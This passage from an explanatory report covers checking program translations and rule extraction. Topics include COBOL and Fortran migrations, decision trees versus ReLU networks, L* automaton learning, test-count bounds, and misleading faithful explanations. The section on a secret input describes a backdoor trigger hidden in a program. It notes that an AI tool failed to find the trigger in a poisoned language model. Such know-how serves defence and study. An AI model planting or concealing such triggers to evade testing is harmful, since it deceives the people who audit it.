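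The Java version passed all 849 tests, but more than half of the planted faults would have left that score unchanged, which is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on its own. Agreement on many tests can still put an upper limit on how often two programs differ on similar inputs, as the next section explains.

### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Hobbyists who reconstruct old video games can use a much stricter check. They have the game's machine code but not its source code, so they write new source code that reproduces the game. In the strictest projects, the new source must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. If every byte matches, the two programs are equivalent for all inputs, so nobody has to search for tests.

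This used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it, and that the community site decomp.dev had announced it was closing because AI had damaged the social side of the work. TechSpot attributed the success of AI agents partly to the automatic check, which lets an agent keep trying until the result matches.

The bank cannot use this check because Java and COBOL programs do not compile to the same machine code, even when both are correct. Matching bytes also do not show what a programmer meant. A finished game usually contains none of the original names or comments, so someone who recovers the formula for a sword's damage may still have to guess which number stands for the player's strength.

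### From Fortran to C++

*Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (Mistral, September 2026) describes how the French AI company helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++. Mistral wanted the new program to be readable as well as equivalent to the old one. The Fortran program, which simulates an underground reservoir, had no tests, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments.

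Before translating anything, the team added instructions to the Fortran that saved its values at chosen points in a run. The operator's engineers picked the intermediate results that mattered most. Agents could then load the saved values into a translated C++ module and compare the results. In one example, the Fortran gave a gas density of 42.71834, which became the reference value for the new code. Checking intermediate results helps locate a fault, because a wrong final result could come from anywhere in the 40,000 lines.

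It took three attempts to organise the agents:

- **One agent for each routine, without supervision.** After a week the code worked, but Mistral describes it as Fortran retyped in C++ syntax. It kept the old program's shared variables and its jumps from one line to another.
- **Teams of agents that planned, coded, tested and reviewed.** The code was much better, but the agents got stuck on difficult bugs and nobody was there to help.
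- **A person directing agents that coded, tested and reviewed, one module at a time.** This kept the better code and gave the agents someone to turn to.

The first attempt shows that behavioural equivalence is not enough, because a translation can match the old program on every test and be just as opaque. The company then still does not know its own rules. Vals AI rates the readability of code separately from the tests for the same reason. Mistral also used more than a hundred agents to document the Fortran, starting with routines that call no others and working upwards, so that each explanation could build on earlier ones.

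The code example in Mistral's article shows why the numerical check matters. Both versions estimate gas density from a table. As printed, the Fortran uses the same row of the table for every cell of the reservoir, while the C++ looks up a row based on each cell's pressure. Mistral probably simplified the code for readers, but if the real programs differed in this way, their results would usually disagree wherever cells needed different rows. Mistral does not report how many checkpoints the programs passed or how much of the code those checkpoints covered, so the article is more useful as a description of the method than as proof of the result.

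### IBM's objection

IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, falling 13 percent, after Anthropic announced an AI tool for COBOL, according to Tom's Hardware. Rob Thomas (2026), who heads IBM's software business, responded to the debate about such tools in *Lost in Translation* on February 23. He argues that translating code is different from modernising a system and captures "almost none of the actual complexity".

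Thomas's reason is that a COBOL program on a mainframe depends on the surrounding hardware and software for speed, security and recovery from failures. A company that leaves the mainframe has to redesign how it stores data and replace the software that keeps transactions consistent. He says these tasks make up most of the work.

IBM has an interest in this argument because it makes the mainframes. It also sells an AI translator, which *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes and evaluates. Thomas would rather customers used AI to improve their programs and kept them on IBM's machines.

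Still, the tests in this section support part of what he says. Suppose an account contains $100 and two people try to withdraw $80 at the same moment. If the new system lets both requests read the balance before either changes it, it may pay out $160. A test that runs one withdrawal at a time won't reveal this. The Locksmith Loop uses stand-ins for the databases and other outside systems, so it can't show whether the real replacements will handle such cases correctly.

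Cognition (2026), which sells coding agents and has the opposite interest, makes a similar distinction. It estimates that 30 to 50 percent of COBOL migrations involve batch programs, which run on a schedule and turn known inputs into known outputs. An agent can keep revising its code until it produces the same outputs. Cognition said in April 2026 that migrating systems that serve customers live still required human help.

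Thomas's claim that translation captures almost none of the complexity goes too far, though. By his own estimate, about 40 percent of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe, where much of his argument does not apply. One of his own success stories also suggests that understanding the code is a significant part of the problem. A social insurance organisation used IBM's tool to find unnecessary COBOL, which cut search time from about eight hours to 30 minutes.

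Companies often run the old and new systems side by side before they switch, as Ferenczi and colleagues note. This is expensive, and rare cases may not come up during the trial, but it tests the new program on real data and under real load.

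## Limits on what can be extracted: size, questions and rival rule sets

More testing can catch differences that a trial run misses, but some limits on extraction would remain no matter how carefully people worked. The first concerns the length of the rules.

### A rule that needs 1,024 leaves

Suppose a panel has *n* switches, and a lamp lights whenever an odd number of them are on. This is the parity function. A decision tree that predicts the lamp by testing one switch at a time has to test all *n* switches on every path, because flipping an untested switch would change the right answer but not the leaf the tree reaches. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 2ⁿ settings, which means 1,024 leaves for 10 switches and more than a million for 20.

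Allowing some errors barely helps. A leaf is right for exactly half of the settings that reach it, unless its path tests all 10 switches, in which case only one setting reaches it. A tree with 100 leaves can therefore be right on at most 100 + 924/2 = 562 of the 1,024 settings, or 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) proves a similar result for a wider family of functions.

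A small neural network has no such trouble. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes one with four inner units that computes the parity of three bits from their sum. The units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The same idea works for 10 switches with 10 units. If *s* switches are on, the network computes

relu(*s*) − 2 relu(*s* − 1) + 2 relu(*s* − 2) − 2 relu(*s* − 3) + …

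with one term for each switch. For *s* = 3 this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for *s* = 4 it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0.

But the tree needs 1,024 leaves only because each test checks a single switch. With TREPAN's "at least *m* of these *n*" tests, a tree can apply the same rule to 10 switches using 10 tests and 11 leaves. The rule can also be written in one sentence, as "Count the switches that are on and check whether the total is odd." If an extracted tree keeps growing, it's worth trying another form of rule before concluding that the model has no short one.

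### Trees that match a network exactly

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that anyone who has the weights of a feedforward ReLU network can convert it into a tree without any error. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree tests the units one after another. In the version in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), a network with *n* units becomes a tree *n* levels deep.

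Such a tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, present this as an advantage, because a few units can represent a very large tree. But a tree that large is impractical for a person to read. The medical networks in *NeuroRule* had 48 inner units, so a tree for one of them could have up to 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, leaves.

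Many of these combinations are impossible, though. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line. Thirty-two lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions, far fewer than the 4.3 billion on-off combinations of 32 units. With four inputs, the maximum is 41,449.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, take advantage of this by creating a branch only if some input can reach it. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree then grows only as a power of the layers' width. That power rises with the number of inputs, so exact conversion is much more practical for problems with few inputs. They converted networks for two control tasks, each in under a minute. For driving a car up a hill, which has two inputs, software verified the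 trees up to 21 times faster than the networks. For balancing a pole, which has four inputs, it verified them up to twice as fast.

An exact tree can still be hard to understand. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) converted networks with two layers of five units into exact trees that averaged between about 10 and 282 rules, depending on the task. One task was to decide from a pixel's red, green and blue values whether it shows human skin. The researchers compared the exact tree with a tree from C5, the successor to C4.5, and with their own hybrid method.

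| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5, testing one colour at a time | 48 | 2.6 | 91.9% |
| Hybrid | 8 | 5.3 | 92.6% |
| Exact conversion | 29 | 11.0 | 100% |

One of the C5 rules classifies a pixel as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. A rule from the exact tree has 11 conditions, and the first is

−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23

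This is easy to calculate, but hardly anyone could picture the colours it describes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each rule's region on a colour chart, which works well for three inputs but is not much use for thirty.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* limits the growth in another way, by building only the branches that the training cases reach. Extrapolating from smaller networks, the researchers estimate that they could convert a network with 10,000 inner units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and that the 2020 method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. They accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, and summarise them by showing how much each input contributes to the output.

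The tree is also "exact" only for inputs that switch on a combination of units that occurred in the training data. It has no branch for a new combination until someone adds one, and should return "unknown" until then. The network's strangest behaviour could well occur on such inputs.

Tools for large networks are still scarce. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that the methods in the 89 papers they reviewed mostly suit shallow networks, which have few layers.

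### One secret input

People who can only query a system may miss behavior that very few inputs trigger. Suppose a programmer hid a password of *n* bits in the bank's loan program, which approves any application containing the password and otherwise behaves normally. Each failed attempt rules out only one string, so finding the password can take up to 2ⁿ queries. For 64 bits, a tester making a billion queries a second might need 585 years. A surrogate could therefore have almost perfect fidelity and still leave the password out.

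Access to the internals can make the exception much easier to find. In readable source code, it may be a single line, like the condition for branch 17, and a search for untested branches in an old program can start from that line. Neural networks are harder to search. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed to find the trigger in a poisoned language model. Even ordinary code can hide the password by storing only a scrambled version of it, as login systems do, so that a reader would know a secret input exists but not what it is.

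A narrow domain removes the problem entirely. If a program takes only 10 yes-or-no inputs, a tester can try all 1,024 combinations.

### Learning an automaton from questions

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that shows how much a second kind of question can help. It learns a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The state in which it finishes determines whether it accepts the string. L* relies on a teacher who answers two kinds of question:

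- **Membership:** Does the machine accept this string?
- **Equivalence:** Is this guess at the whole machine correct? If not, which string shows the difference?

Suppose the hidden machine computes parity, accepting only strings with an odd number of 1s. L* first tests the empty string, "0" and "1". Of these, the machine accepts only "1", so "1" must lead to a new state. L* then tests "10", which the machine accepts, and "11", which it rejects, so in the new state a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the start. After these five membership questions, L* has a complete guess with two states, "even" and "odd", and submits it to the teacher, who confirms it. The two states work for strings of any length, whereas the tree needed 1,024 leaves for 10 switches.

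*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies this approach to transformers, explains why the second kind of question matters. Asking it keeps the time L* needs growing only polynomially with the number of states, whereas finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples alone is NP-hard in general.

If the machine also accepts one secret string of 20 binary digits with an even number of 1s, the answers to the five questions don't change, so L* makes the same guess. The true machine needs only 23 states, and L* could learn it quickly if the teacher supplied the secret string as a counterexample. But a neural network can be used only to answer membership questions, so someone has to find the counterexample another way, among about a million strings of that length.

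Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples. They grouped these states into clusters and treated each cluster as a state of a second, rougher automaton. Whenever this automaton and the one proposed by L* classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on the string to see which was wrong. If the L* automaton was wrong, L* received the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, they split a cluster and continued. The search ended when the two automata agreed, although the network could still differ from both.

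This worked very well on networks that had learned simple languages. The researchers trained nine networks of one type on random automata with 10 states. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8 percent, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. The ninth had 155 states.

A harder test used strings with balanced brackets. Each counterexample let L* handle one more level of nesting. It reached eight levels within 400 seconds with the cluster method, but only two or three with random testing. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, even though it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

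Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. But they could not extract a usable rule. Their last complete guess, an automaton with 134 states, was barely better than chance on the training strings. They suspect the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to capture.

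### How many agreeing tests are enough

Random tests cannot prove that two systems are identical, but they can limit how often the systems differ. Suppose a surrogate and a model disagree on at least a share ε of the inputs they will meet. A tester draws *m* of those inputs independently and at random. Each has at most a 1 − ε chance of showing agreement, so the chance that all of them do is at most

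(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−ε*m*)

The tester wants this chance to be no more than δ. Setting e^(−ε*m*) equal to δ and solving for *m* gives

*m* = ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 3.0 / 0.001, or about 3,000 tests. If the systems agree on all 3,000, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on fewer than one input in a thousand. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes only about 6,900 tests, but lowering the disagreement limit to one in a million takes about 3 million, even at 95 percent confidence.

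The result holds only for inputs like those in the sample. By the same formula, the email network's perfect score on 2,000 test strings puts its error rate on such strings below 0.15 percent. The network's error on "25.net" doesn't contradict this, because the test strings were valid addresses and slightly altered copies of them. Someone trying to fool the network would try other kinds of strings too.

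The formula also doesn't apply to the 849 tests on which the COBOL program and its Java translation agreed, because those tests were not a random sample. To use it, the researchers would have to draw a new random sample of real inputs after the last repair.

Even a valid bound may not protect the people affected by rare errors. If one application in 5,000 triggers a forgotten exception in the bank's program, 3,000 random tests have a 55 percent chance of missing it. An error rate of one in 5,000 would still be within the bound of one in a thousand, but every applicant covered by the exception could get the wrong decision.

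Letting the rules return "unknown" for inputs unlike the tested ones helps, because the bank can then send those applications to a loan officer and claim the bound only for the rest.

### Many rules, equally good

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for when many different models are about equally accurate. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. In one of his examples, a statistician looks for the 5 of 30 variables that together best predict an outcome. There are more than 140,000 ways to choose five, and several may predict almost equally well while suggesting that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

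Xin, Zhong, Rudin and colleagues later showed in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) how to list every small decision tree that scores within a chosen margin of the best one. Choosing among such models can change the prediction for a particular person, as it did with the rule lists for rearrest.

The same thing happens when the rules copy a model instead of predicting the truth. Suppose the bank's model refuses people with high debt who have held their job for less than two years. Most of those people are young, so the rule "refuse if debt is high and the applicant is under 25" might match the model on 99 percent of past applications. The rule would be very faithful to the model's decisions but give the wrong reason for them. A refused applicant might complain of age discrimination when the real reason was a new job.

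The bank can settle this case with one query, an application from a 50-year-old with high debt and one year in the job. If the model refuses it, the rule about age is wrong. Researchers who had only a file of past COMPAS scores could not test a rule this way.

Researchers cannot use queries to tell apart two rules that give the same answer to every input, such as the Clock and Pizza methods of addition. They need other evidence, for example from the network's internals.

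A decision tree's score jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of a box-shaped region, while a neural network's score changes gradually. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer can still reproduce the box exactly when a fixed cutoff is applied to its score. Very different scores can lead to the same decisions, so high accuracy can hide large differences in the scores.

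Two models that make the same decisions can disagree once someone moves the cutoff. Suppose two loan models both refuse applicants whose risk score is above 0.5, and they agree on everyone. One applicant scores 0.51 on the first model and 0.99 on the second. If the bank raises the cutoff to 0.6, only the second model still refuses that applicant. Rules extracted from the old decisions can't show which applicants the change will affect.

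Whether rival rules are a problem depends on the purpose of the extraction, much as in Zhou's dilemma. A regulator has to know which rule the model actually follows, and will often need to examine its internals to find out. A bank that only wants a good replacement can pick the rule that is easiest to check and defend, though finding the shortest one may be as hard as it was for J-Miner. Where two equally good rules give an applicant different answers, the bank's system can return "unknown" and leave the decision to a person.

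### What people do with the rules

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, showed that faithful rules can mislead people by leaving out features the model uses. They deliberately built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and then produced rules that closely matched its decisions but replaced race and gender with correlated features. Law students who saw these rules were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw rules that included race and gender.

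A rule can have high fidelity even if it omits the attribute the model uses. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one ethnic group and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to the group, and 95 of them live in the same district, along with 5 applicants from outside the group. The rule "refuse anyone from that district" differs from the model only on the 5 members of the group who live elsewhere and the 5 other applicants from the district, so its fidelity is 99 percent even though it never mentions ethnicity.

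No fidelity score would expose this. A regulator who can query the model should change only the applicant's ethnicity and see whether the decision changes. A regulator with access to the internals could also check directly whether the model uses ethnicity. People who receive only the printed rules can do neither, which is a strong reason not to let a company be the sole source of explanations for its own model.

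Showing people a model's true rules doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a simple formula with either two or eight features. The researchers either displayed the model's weights or hid them, and the predictions were the same in every version.

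People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors on some unusual apartments, so being able to apply a rule is clearly a different skill from noticing when it doesn't fit the case. The researchers think the extra numbers overloaded people.

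This is discouraging for anyone who expects readable rules to protect people automatically. Someone estimating the prices of one apartment after another mostly wants to finish, not to look for oddities such as the asthma rule. Directing attention to the unusual cases would probably help. A model for ordinary apartments could return "unknown" for one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the person would have to estimate the price without a misleading number on the screen.
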